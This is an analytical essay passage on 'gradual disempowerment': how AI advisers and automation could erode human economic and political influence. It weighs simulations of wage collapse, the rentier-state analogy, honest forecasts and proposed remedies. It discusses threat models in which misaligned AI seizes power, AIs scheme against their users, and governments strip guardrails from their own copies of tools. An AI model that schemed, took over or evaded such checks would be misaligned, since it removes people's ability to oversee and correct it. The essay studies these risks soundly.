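Kulveit and colleagues describe the economy as mostly people making things for other people. They put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of US GDP and pay for labour at about 60 per cent, a share they say has held for over a century. A woman who buys coffee every morning slightly influences what farmers plant, using money she has mainly because somebody pays her to work.

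Companies make what sells, so wage earners' influence over production depends on their share of spending. Suppose total income is $100, workers get $60, owners get $40, and everyone spends what they get. If income then grows to $400 while the workers' share falls to 20 per cent, workers have $80. They live better than before, but their share of spending has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent, so companies will respond more to what owners want. This loss of influence is relative disempowerment. If income had only doubled, a 20 per cent share would have given workers $40, and they would have been poorer too.

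Jobs also give people explicit influence, because workers can strike or refuse to work in industries they think harmful. Kulveit and colleagues expect both threats to lose force once employers can use AI instead. At the furniture company, the ten planners who left can no longer strike, but the two who remain could probably do more damage by striking than any two of the original twelve, because nobody else knows how to run the planning.

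### A simulation in which wages collapse

Kulveit and colleagues include a chart in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do every task. The chart simplifies simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). The paper splits all work into small tasks and assumes that machines first take over those that need the least computing. The tasks depend on one another. For example, a well-designed chair is worth little if nobody delivers it.

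With the values that Korinek and Suh use, the wage is

w = A × (1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]²

Here Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital (such as machines and buildings) per worker, and A is general productivity. The formula holds while Φ is below K/(K + 1). Beyond that point, the tasks that only humans can do cannot absorb all the workers, so some compete directly with machines. Everyone's wage then drops to A, the amount a unit of capital earns.

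The table applies the formula to their starting values, with K at 4.6 and machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks. The starting wage is 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays the same | Wage if capital doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers wages. Extra capital raises wages, because the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. With twice the capital, wages are higher at 70 per cent automation than at 61 per cent, and then they fall steeply. At 90 per cent, a tenth of the tasks still need a person and output is 2.4 times its starting level, but workers get only about a tenth of that output, down from two-thirds.

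Wages therefore depend on how fast capital grows and whether the human-only tasks ever run out. In one simulation, these tasks run out in 20 years, and wages rise slightly before collapsing. In a second, they run out in five years, and wages collapse after about three. In a third, they shrink by 1 per cent a year and never run out, and wages keep rising. In a fourth, machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start rising again around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce.

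These results depend on what else is scarce. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario.

### How far advice alone could go

A goal-free tool can work out the best route for a van, but someone or something has to drive the van. In the simulations, advice can raise Φ but can't bring it to 100 per cent, so human tasks run out only if machines also act. Like the warehouse scaffold, those machines wouldn't need aims of their own, but a society full of them would no longer be using AI only for advice.

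The table is less reassuring, because it shows that wages can collapse well before every task is automated. If advice and existing machines together covered 90 per cent of tasks, capital would have to grow to about three and a half times its starting level to bring wages back to 100. Advice seems unlikely to cover that many tasks, since cooking, nursing and roofing would still need people. The fourth simulation, in which wages are low for some years and then recover, seems the closest match. Korinek and Suh suggest that rapid automation of cognitive jobs could cause such a path.

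An average wage can also obscure large differences between workers. In a version of the model where workers have different skills, a shrinking group of stars earns more and more while most workers lose. The two planners might be among the stars.

Whether an occupation shrinks also depends on demand. Suppose a tool doubles what each designer can produce, and prices halve. The industry then needs 25 per cent fewer designers if customers buy one and a half times as much, but 25 per cent more if they buy two and a half times as much. Demand for some work is unlikely to grow much, however cheap it becomes. A US president, for example, doesn't need five times as many budgets analysed when each analysis costs less. Jason Furman, who once chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analysis, according to EconoTimes'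 *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Korinek and Suh also consider jobs that people choose to keep human even when machines could do them, such as those of judges and priests. With enough of these jobs, wages keep growing after full automation becomes possible. A law restricting AI to giving advice would have a similar effect, because only people could act on the advice. The pay for that work would depend on whether it took any skill, and clicking "accept" takes almost none.

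### Jobs and pay so far

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records to track US employment after the release of ChatGPT. It found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

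Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures are descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Some of the differences also began before generative AI was in wide use, a point *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes in its title. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research in which the apparent effect is much weaker in some settings after controlling for remote work, and other studies that find no distinct fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap with that control.

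The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two studies, one from Denmark and one from the United States, that found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment. EconoTimes reports that the Yale Budget Lab reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. Effects on particular kinds of work are easier to see. According to the safety report, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. Another study found that demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24 per cent.

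The effect of goal-free tools depends most on how people use them. In the payroll data, young workers lost ground mainly in occupations where AI tends to do the task itself. Where people mostly use AI to support their own work, employment held steady or rose, particularly for experienced workers. A tool that only advises is mostly used in this second way, which suggests it would displace fewer people than current AI does. The comparison is imperfect, because the two groups of occupations differ in other ways, and because an employer whose planner gets advice from AI may not hire a second planner.

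Young workers also did worse in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach from textbooks. A goal-free tool would have that knowledge too, so it might displace some beginners even if it only gave advice.

The labour share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, has also fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.9 per cent for US businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that figure for a different measure, covering the whole economy. By that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half of US income.

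AI is probably not the main cause of the fall in the labour share so far. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom. New York Fed economists writing on the blog Liberty Street Economics put the share 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level and find that this decline was much like earlier ones. The think tank ITIF adds that a lower wage share doesn't have to mean higher profits, and that households have other sources of income. The 1.6-point drop is also tiny compared with the simulated fall from two-thirds to a tenth. Still, the figures show that the labour share can decline for two decades while people go on working and voting much as before.

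### Why governments need people

Governments depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this dependence is a large part of why states came to respond to their citizens. A government that wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. It also needed most people to pay taxes willingly, because no state can collect everything by force.

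Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less. They can use the oil money to keep the elites and the army loyal, and because they collect little tax, people may take less part in politics. Political scientists call these countries rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to behave similarly.

The tax base could shift from workers to owners. Suppose a government taxes all income at 25 per cent. Out of $100 in total income, workers earn $60 and pay $15 in tax, while owners earn $40 and pay $10. If total income then doubles and owners get all the growth, workers still pay $15 but owners pay $35. The workers' share of tax revenue falls from 60 to 30 per cent.

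But the oil comparison is a poor fit for goal-free tools. A few hundred people can run an oil field, but a furniture company needs workers to make chairs even if its forecasts are perfect. In a general strike, the government would soon lose most of the owners' $35 as well as the workers' $15. Owners can also move abroad, which an oil field can't, so a government that depended on their taxes would have to keep them happy. It would still answer to people, though to fewer and richer ones. Oil money also doesn't always have the effect that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

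A government could tax owners to support people who had lost their wages. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the problem rather than solve it, because citizens would then depend on the state for their income. They could still vote against the government, but they could no longer pressure it by threatening to stop work, since its revenue would not come from taxing their wages.

### Protests that the police expect

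People who can't influence a government by voting or paying taxes can still protest. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it puts pressure on officials. They also have surveillance and autonomous weapons in mind, but forecasts alone could make protest much less effective.

Suppose a country has 50 towns, and protests break out in five of them in a typical week. Containing each protest takes 200 officers. If the police don't know where the protests will be, they need 10,000 officers to cover every town. With a tool that forecasts the locations accurately, they need 1,000. Even though the tool does none of the policing, the government now depends on a tenth as many people.

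Needing fewer officers also lets a government rely on only the most loyal. If one officer in five would willingly break up a peaceful protest, a force of 10,000 contains 2,000 such officers. That is too few to guard 50 towns, but with good forecasts they could guard the five where protests are likely and have 1,000 to spare. The government could also ask the predictor which officers would be likely to refuse, and post them elsewhere. An honest tool would answer that question as accurately as any other unless its designers had added a guardrail to block it, and a government with its own copy could remove the guardrail.

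Forecasts wouldn't always favour the government. Where people hide their opinions out of fear, there is little evidence of what they think, so a well-calibrated forecast would be very uncertain. If the forecasts were public, protesters could use them too. Many people will join a crowd of 50,000 but not a crowd of 200, so a published forecast of a large crowd might bring one about. A government that expects a riot over bread prices may also find it cheaper to lower the price than to send the police. The protesters would then get what they wanted without protesting, as long as the government believed they otherwise would have.

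### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

A state that uses AI only for advice still needs people to carry out its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues count this need as one of the oldest limits on power. Officials use their own judgement when they apply the law, soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces.

Some refusals come from doubt about the facts. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm. Accurate tools would make such refusals rarer, mostly for good reason, because an officer would be reckless to ignore a system that had given no false alarms in 20 years.

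Other refusals come from conscience, and better forecasts don't remove the reasons for them. A soldier who thinks it wrong to shoot at a crowd will still think so after learning that the crowd has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the palace. People who defer to a tool about facts may still decide for themselves what they are willing to do. Experiments on following advice provide little evidence about this, because most used tasks such as reasoning puzzles, where a wrong answer hurt nobody.

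It is harder to refuse when nobody gives an obviously cruel order. Imagine a benefits officer whose screen shows a 92 per cent probability that a claimant has undeclared income, and a box she can tick to stop the payment. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and she stops a hundred payments at that probability in a week, on average about eight of those claimants will have done nothing wrong, and she cannot tell which. She could refuse to stop any payment without a hearing, but she would have to recognise that ticking the box is something she can refuse to do, and she would fall behind colleagues who just ticked it.

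The number of officials matters too. Suppose each person who works on a harmful policy has a 2 per cent chance of resigning in protest or telling a newspaper. With a hundred people, the chance that at least one does so is about 87 per cent. With ten, it is about 18 per cent. This assumes that they decide independently, though in practice one resignation often encourages others. If Furman is right that ten people could do much of the work of the Council of Economic Advisers, a smaller staff would save money but also make such protests less likely.

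Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law means. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson replies that this sounds fine if the AI is on people's side, and that refusing to hand decisions to something more competent and less selfish than people may be a grave mistake. Kulveit asked in return whose side the AI would be on. He argued that politicians would merely approve its decisions if it served the state as an institution, and that the country would be on its way to a dictatorship if it served the president personally. A tool without goals takes neither side and answers whoever is allowed to question it, so a parliament would have a much better chance of keeping some influence over the laws it passed if its members could question the same tool as the president.

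### If people own everything

Davidson's main objection to the argument is that somebody has to receive the income that workers lose. If AI systems earn no wages, it all goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, because it's so easy to make more of them, and they would have nothing left to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people. Owners wouldn't need to understand the economy, because they could have AI invest for them. He therefore expects wealth to become very concentrated, but still owned by people.

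Davidson makes a similar argument about political office. He agrees that governments have less reason to look after citizens whose work they don't need, but argues that presidents, ministers and the heads of the leading AI companies would keep their formal powers. He doesn't see why a few dozen such people would compete so fiercely, or let their culture drift so far, that they lost control themselves, particularly if honest advisers were warning them. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if AI did what people wanted, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

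The objection is strongest when the tools have no goals. Such tools have no bank accounts, so every dollar of income already belongs to a person or to an institution that people run, and Davidson's points about AI wages and taxes are unnecessary. The ten planners' lost salaries go to the company's shareholders, its customers, the two planners who stayed and the supplier of the tool.

David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, replied that income from capital is less secure than wages. If a government seizes people's savings, someone who earns $30,000 from work and $10,000 from savings can get by, but someone who gets all $40,000 from savings is left with nothing. Property rights have always depended on the state, but people who can work have something to fall back on. Duvenaud also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or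 xAI. Another participant answered that AI systems would face at least the same barriers, so the restriction would mostly help the people who were allowed to invest.

This reply holds even if AI has no goals, but only to the extent that people lose their wages, and many would keep them if the tools only gave advice. It is also an argument about one group of people taking another group's property. As a remedy, Davidson proposes that the state tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. That would spread ownership, but it would do little to address Duvenaud's worry, because a later government could repeal the law.

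A third co-author suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI then take over and do as it pleased. This can't happen with goal-free tools, because they wouldn't try to take over.

Kulveit's own reply was about formal power. The British government does many things in the name of the King, who decides almost none of them. Its tax authority descends from the customs collectors of the thirteenth century, when the king had a lot of say over duties and could spend the revenue. Kulveit asked why Davidson expected presidents and chief executives to keep their power any better, since the person at the top of a large institution often serves it more than they control it.

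One participant objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded. James II lost his throne, and his successor had to accept much less power. After seeing revolutions in America and in France, where Louis XVI was beheaded, later British kings gave up most of the power they had left. On this account, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender in the rest, than like a gradual loss that nobody resists.

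The analogy is also harder to apply to goal-free tools, because the kings lost their power to Parliament, whose members wanted it, while a predictor doesn't want a minister's power. The analogy therefore supports the claim that some people will lose power to others much better than the claim that everyone will lose it.

The British monarch's power to refuse bills faded without a fight. Queen Anne refused one in 1708, and no monarch has done so since. The power still exists in law, but a monarch who used it now would cause a constitutional crisis. A finance minister could end up in a milder version of this position. Suppose she inherits a rule that the budget should protect as many jobs as possible and, like her predecessors, adopts whichever option has the best forecast. The decision is still hers, and no tool would stop her from putting clean rivers first. But her officials have only ever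 worked with the jobs rule, employers have planned around it, and voters would want to know why she was rejecting the budget with the best forecast.

In that case no person would be directing events, so this kind of loss wouldn't be power concentration. It would also be much easier to undo than the loss of the throne. A determined minister could reverse it in a single budget, provided she still had a few people who could write a different one.

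## Whether honest forecasts would let people stop the process

The finance minister who inherited the jobs rule usually asks her forecasting tool how many jobs each tax would eliminate. She could also ask it whether the country is losing the ability to choose a budget for reasons other than jobs, and change the rule if the answer worried her.

Critics of the disempowerment hypothesis on LessWrong argue that people will ask AI advisers where different ways of running a government or a company lead, and will avoid any that would leave everyone powerless. They see this as a basic reason not to expect disempowerment. It would be strange if people with capable, honest advisers never asked, or ignored the answer. Ministers, board members and shareholders care a lot about whether they are about to lose power, and each of them can vote to keep it without first making a deal with anyone.

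In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson adds that few people would have to cooperate to stop the process, since only a few states and companies lead in AI. He argues that their leaders would want truthful AI, be able to get it, and use it to learn what was coming. This is partly why he considers extreme power concentration much more likely than everyone losing power despite aligned AI. He also thinks most of the work on the problem can wait, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond.

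Goal-free tools make this objection stronger. One of the LessWrong critics thought there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that AI systems able to replace people would scheme, or secretly work against their users. A predictor with no preferences has no reason to hide an unwelcome forecast, so the objection no longer depends on AI systems not scheming. It still requires that somebody asks for a forecast, the answer is clear, people believe it, those who believe it can act together, and acting would not yet do them too much harm.

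### Asking the right question

Asking the tool whether people are losing control takes almost no effort. If the ministry doesn't ask, a journalist or an opposition party can, and can publish the answer. It is hard to believe that nobody in the country would ever ask.

But the people making the decisions might only ask about their own part. Suppose 2,000 public offices each consider replacing some of their analysts with a tool, and each office that does so cuts the country's chance of coping without the tools in an emergency by 0.05 per cent of its value at the time. An office that asks how much its own decision matters will correctly learn that it matters very little. If all 2,000 offices go ahead, the chance falls to 37 per cent of what it was.

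The question also has no deadline. "Policy myopia" often means that officials attend to prominent but minor issues and neglect important ones that get less notice. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that the problem goes deeper because, once AI systems allocate resources according to prominence, institutions come to see human deliberation as a delay and cut it. A tool that only answers questions doesn't allocate resources, but a busy minister can still neglect a question.

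Jan Kulveit has complained that even thoughtful people avoid the subject. In an essay on what he calls shell games and flinches, he describes conversations in which people keep shifting attention away from the hard part of the problem. Someone who worries about wages might hear that the state will redistribute income, and someone who worries about the state might hear that voters will control it. Others leave the problem to future AI, which is roughly what the honest-adviser objection does. The objection could still be right, but people would have to ask the AI for its forecasts.

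A law could solve most of this problem by requiring a national audit office to assess every year how all the country's uses of AI tools together affect its ability to govern itself, and to publish its findings.

### Getting a clear answer

A predictor gives the probability of a statement, but "people have lost control" is too vague to score. Even today, a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably get a particular data centre closed, because courts and property rights protect its owner. A better statement would be "In 2060, parliament could adopt the budget the tool ranks last, and the ministry could implement it within a year."

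Publishing the forecast could also make it wrong. Suppose people would reform how they use the tools if the published chance of disempowerment were above 30 per cent, and the reform would cut the true chance to 5 per cent. At 30 per cent or below, they would do nothing, and the true chance would be 60 per cent. No published number would then be accurate. The audit office can avoid this by asking for two forecasts, one assuming no reform and one assuming reform. It can then publish both 60 and 5 per cent, which stay accurate whatever people decide.

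Real answers would probably be less dramatic. No country has relied on such tools for 40 years, so even an honest, well-calibrated predictor would have limited evidence, and it might give 25 per cent without the reform and 15 per cent with it. A government could reasonably act on that difference or decide that other problems were more urgent.

An honest tool might not answer every follow-up question. In one reply to the critics, a hypothetical assistant confirms the problem, declines for legal reasons to help destabilise the government, and offers mental health advice instead. A guardrail against political unrest might block the same question in a goal-free tool, even though the tool would have no wish to protect the government.

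### Believing it

By the time the tool's forecast matters, people would be relying on the tool for most other things. Participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment followed about 80 per cent of a chatbot's wrong answers, so people seem more likely to trust a chatbot too much than too little. The habit of deferring to the tool creates the danger, but it would also make people more likely to believe the tool's warning.

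A warning about 2060 is harder to trust than a demand forecast because nobody can check it in time, and it is also less welcome. In Davidson's attempt at the most convincing version of gradual disempowerment, most people choose AI systems that play down the danger. They take warnings as attacks on their status and ignore rigorous studies showing that their systems are less reliable. His version needs AI that is accurate where people can check it and misleading where they can't. Honest tools would not mislead people this way, but a company that profits from dependence could still pay people to cast doubt on the warning.

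### Acting together

In reply to the objection, one participant in the LessWrong debate points out that agreed scientific warnings about the climate have not produced enough action. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments, has given them a clear answer that most of them say they believe. An article on the website Resilience quotes the panel's explanation that politics, economics and power are "central to explaining why broad commitments do not always translate to urgent action". The panel expects lasting cooperation only when its benefits exceed its cost and the main actors' interests are close enough. Bremer and Wagner write in *A Model at its Limits* that the panel has become a model of governance led by science and arguably faces an identity crisis.

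The comparison shows that the first three conditions are not enough, but it may exaggerate how hard the fourth would be. Suppose a measure costs a country $10 billion and brings $30 billion of benefits. If the measure is a cut in emissions, a country with 2 per cent of the world's people might get only $0.6 billion of those benefits, so it loses by acting alone. If the measure keeps enough economists, doctors and engineers able to work without AI, most of the $30 billion stays in the country, so it gains even if no other country does the same. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is another hopeful precedent. Few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were available.

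Davidson expects coordination to be fairly easy because governments can regulate companies, few companies and states lead in AI, and honest AI would help them negotiate. The leaders also deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the others for cheating. His argument fits the development of AI better than its use, because thousands of firms and millions of families decide how much to rely on its advice. A legislature could still bind all the firms in its country, for example with a penalty that removes what they gain by skipping review.

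Countries have no legislature above them. A simple model from the LessWrong debate has two teams, and whichever is more powerful at the end of the week survives. One team does whatever its AI predicts will win, while the other insists that its people stay in charge. The first team wins, but its people are no longer in charge. A critic asked why only one team should survive. The objection is a good one for most rivalries between countries, because a country can usually survive even if a rival makes decisions faster. The first team's advantage is smaller still when the tools only advise, because people on both teams have to carry out the decisions. The model fits best where a short delay can be fatal, as in missile defence.

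Accurate advice could also make agreement harder. It would help two countries detect cheating and see what they would lose by failing to agree, but it would also help each of them find threats the other would give in to. A country might refuse a deal because it had an accurate forecast that the deal would weaken it in thirty years.

### Acting while it is still affordable

A slow process gives people many chances to stop it. Suppose that in any one year there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody asks for a forecast, gets a clear answer, convinces others and gets them to act. The chance that they succeed is 88 per cent if stopping remains feasible for 20 years, but 41 per cent if it remains feasible for only five. These figures are too high because they treat each year as independent, when whatever prevented action last year will often prevent it again.

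How long stopping remains practical depends mostly on which skills people have kept. In the fifth year, the ministry can call its economists back from other posts and accept somewhat worse forecasts. In the twenty-fifth year, it would first have to find someone to train new economists, and businesses would have spent two decades planning around the old budgets. The suppliers of the tools would also be richer and better able to lobby.

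The evidence of harm would become clearer over the same period, so people who wait for proof may get it too late to be much use. Forecasts help because they can give a warning before the harm appears. But to act on that warning, people have to accept a definite loss now, while the tools are working well, because of a forecast they can't check.

### Eight paths that honest advice might not close

GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, describes eight ways that people could lose power for good even if AI systems switch off when asked and never try to prevent it. The post, which summarises a draft paper, presents them as possible even if everyone has superhuman advisers that don't scheme. Many involve AI that runs whole organisations, so the table shows which parts of each still apply when AI only gives advice.

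| Path | Does it need AI with goals? | What remains if AI only advises |
|---|---|---|
| A few people end up with all the power | No | Most of it, but this is power concentration |
| People in charge choose to hand power to AI | Yes | They can only adopt a rule to follow forecasts |
| Misaligned AI seizes power | Yes | Nothing |
| Laws give AI rights that prevent shutdown | Mostly | A law could oblige officials to follow forecasts |
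| Culture made by AI changes what people value | Partly | Shared suggestions could still narrow tastes |
| Shutting AI down would cost too much | No | All of it, once people have lost the skills |
| Organisations that overrule AI lose to those that don't | No | It applies where speed matters |
| People never coordinate well enough | No | All of it |

This section concerns the four paths that don't require AI to have goals. The first leaves a few people in control. The other three correspond to the last two conditions of the honest-adviser objection, which are that people can act together and that they can act without losing too much. Honest advice doesn't remove any of these paths, because in each case people may know exactly what is happening and still have too much to lose by stopping it.

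The path in which shutdown becomes too harmful doesn't require deception either, although deception would make it more likely. GideonF expects people who profit from the existing arrangement to defend it in law and culture. They may eventually value the arrangement for its own sake and resist change even when it harms them. They could also exaggerate the risk of a shutdown. An honest predictor would estimate that risk accurately for anyone who asked, but if the country had become dependent enough, the estimate would support the case against shutdown.

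Whether the other paths are permanent depends on the path about coordination. GideonF accepts that automated organisations could run things for any length of time without permanently disempowering people, as long as people could still agree to overrule them. But GideonF expects agreement to be difficult, because each side does best if its rivals overrule their AI first, so that it can overtake them and restore human control at home later. Davidson expects the threat of punishment in later rounds to prevent this. The threat fails if the side that cheats wins so decisively that there are no later rounds, but it is hard to see how better advice alone could bring such a victory.

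### People who refuse

The objection so far assumes that leaders would read forecasts and respond sensibly. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects a less orderly response. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the risk, not feedback that would slow it down, so society in them slides towards catastrophe without much opposition. He thinks history makes that unlikely. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Both revolts had little lasting direct effect, but the people whose jobs AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

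Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, as they already do on AI regulation. This makes a permanent, worldwide loss of control less likely, because a country that had kept its own economists could help train another's. He doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. A failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades, and the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

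Some people have already resisted. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states went against the industry in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. In September, New York City announced a ban on generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, Education Week reported. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

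These events are good evidence that the public is not passive, but much weaker evidence that people would resist depending on good advice. Opponents of data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news outlet Capital B. People would have none of those reasons to object to a forecasting tool that ran cheaply somewhere else. The letter was about the speed of AI development, and development could slow down without anyone relying less on the tools they already had.

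The school bans are the most relevant because they protect unaided practice at the age when people form basic skills. The two districts also acted before the evidence was clear. A Stanford review described by Education Week in November found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in schools could test cause and effect. So people sometimes act on a worry about lost skills without waiting for clear evidence, at least when they are worried about their children's skills.

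Jedlička also relies on reactance, the psychological theory that people resist when they think someone is taking away a freedom they value. Advice that anyone may ignore takes no freedom away, so it would probably provoke less resistance than a system that gives orders. For example, a couple who get excellent advice about their daughter's school have little reason to protest.

### Measuring how much influence people have left

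A warning is easier to act on if it comes with a number that people can follow from year to year. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists three research priorities set by Kulveit and colleagues: learning to tell helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence, finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is badly damaged, and measuring how well remedies work. The 2026 paper warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority.

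*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. Control in this sense has four requirements, and the ministry could test each of them.

- People must be able to set goals and change them. The ministry could give its staff a month to write a budget that puts clean rivers first.
- They need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting. The ministry could check whether anyone would notice a rise in unemployment if the tool failed to report it.
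- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The ministry could switch the tool off for two weeks every year and see what stops working.
- The goals of each part must fit the goals of the whole. Parliament could compare the target in the tool's settings with what it voted for.

These tests would take staff time, and the two weeks without the tool could lead to some bad decisions. But they would be more informative than counting how often officials reject the tool's advice. They also cover institutions, whereas the measure in *Who's in Charge?* covers one person in one situation.

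Oberman models reliance on an AI adviser and measures a person's power by what they could be sure of achieving whatever the adviser told them. In his simplest example, someone who follows advice 90 per cent of the time can be sure of only a tenth of what they could have achieved alone. His wider index of disempowerment builds on this measure but also gives credit to an adviser that actually helps. A ministry with a very good tool might therefore have a reassuring index while what it could guarantee by itself kept shrinking. It should report the index and the guaranteed part separately.

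### Remedies that suit tools

Unaided practice works against deskilling. In the skill model used earlier, people who do a third of their work unaided keep a skill level of 0.5, compared with 0.23 if they do a tenth. Suppose the software triples a buyer's output. If ten buyers each spend a third of their time working without it, the team's output falls by 22 per cent. If one buyer never uses it and the other nine always do, output falls by only 7 per cent, but the company then depends on one person. Competing firms would probably drop even this arrangement to avoid the 7 per cent loss, unless a law or an industry agreement applied to all of them.

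**Independent predictors** help people who can't check a forecast themselves. If two predictors each accept 1 per cent of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.25, both accept about 0.26 per cent. Even a fairly similar second predictor would catch about three-quarters of the false claims the first one accepts. A frontier-scale version of LawZero's system might cost billions of dollars, but if a second one cost $4 billion, 20 countries could share it for $200 million each. They would have to require that it use different data or starting assumptions, which might make it less accurate than the first.

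*The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposes a cheaper way to get variety. Developers would have to give other firms deep access to their models, so users could choose which firm adapted a model to their interests. This would help people whose aims differ from the developer's, but the adapted models would probably still share many of the original's factual errors.

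Greenblatt also wants everyone to have a personal AI representative to help them manage their money, follow politics and protect their rights as voters and shareholders. A goal-free tool could give much of this help as advice. Sceptics reply that a representative can't do much for someone who has nothing to bargain with. One of the ten planners who lost their jobs at the furniture company might get perfect advice and still have no work to withhold. But she would have a vote, and the tool could help her find others who wanted the same thing.

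**Logged overrides** address competitive delegation by showing whether people still review what they approve. The log would record when someone changed a recommendation and why, and when someone accepted one without opening it. At two minutes each, 200 recommendations a week would take almost seven hours to log, while a random tenth would take 40 minutes. If the tool is very accurate, most overrides on questions of fact will turn out to be mistakes, and a manager who sees this in the log may forbid them. The log should therefore list separately the cases where someone accepted the forecast but wanted a different result, because these show whether anyone is still questioning the target.

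**Reserving some decisions for people** would stop advice from turning into automation. Requiring a person's final approval achieves little, because they can click without reading. It would be more useful to reserve the choice of target, the criteria for choosing between accurate forecasts, and decisions to use force or take away someone's income. A yearly vote on the budget's aims takes parliament a few days. Hearings are more expensive. If a benefits office held a $150 hearing for each of 100 claimants with a 92 per cent chance of having undeclared income, it would spend $15,000 to protect about eight innocent people, or roughly $1,900 each.

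Oberman analyses two other safeguards: a fixed limit on how far people follow the advice, and regular wiping of the adviser's memory. Wiping the memory removes an adviser's incentive to cultivate dependence, but a goal-free tool has no such incentive. The limit is more relevant, but it blocks good advice along with bad. Neither safeguard restores lost skill or reverses the changes caused by earlier advice. The people who enforce the limit may also depend on the tools, so Oberman leaves open whether the limit would hold for a whole society.

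All these remedies cost least before anyone knows whether they are necessary. As with insurance, people can support them without agreeing that disempowerment is likely. A country that keeps a few hundred economists in practice can also cope with a cyberattack, a bankrupt supplier or a trade dispute, and those reasons are much easier to explain to voters.

### Handing over on purpose

Some people would object that these remedies protect the wrong thing. Davidson describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could do better in all three respects. He compares human decision-makers in a world with such AI to a ten-year-old making big decisions. On this view, handing decisions to AI could increase people's effective control, because they would get more of what they want.

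*Reframing AI Loss of Control* partly supports him. It treats control as something people have at different levels, so they can lose it at a lower level and still keep it at a higher one. A passenger who can't fly a plane still chooses where to go, and can reach more places than she could on foot. Many democracies handle interest rates in a similar way. Elected politicians set an inflation target or approve a central bank's mandate, experts choose the rates, and politicians can change the mandate if voters want something else.

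People remain in control after such a handover only if they still choose the aim, can tell whether it is being met, and have a workable alternative. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, a country that relied on its tools for everything, but could do without them after five difficult years, would be in a weak position but not permanently disempowered.

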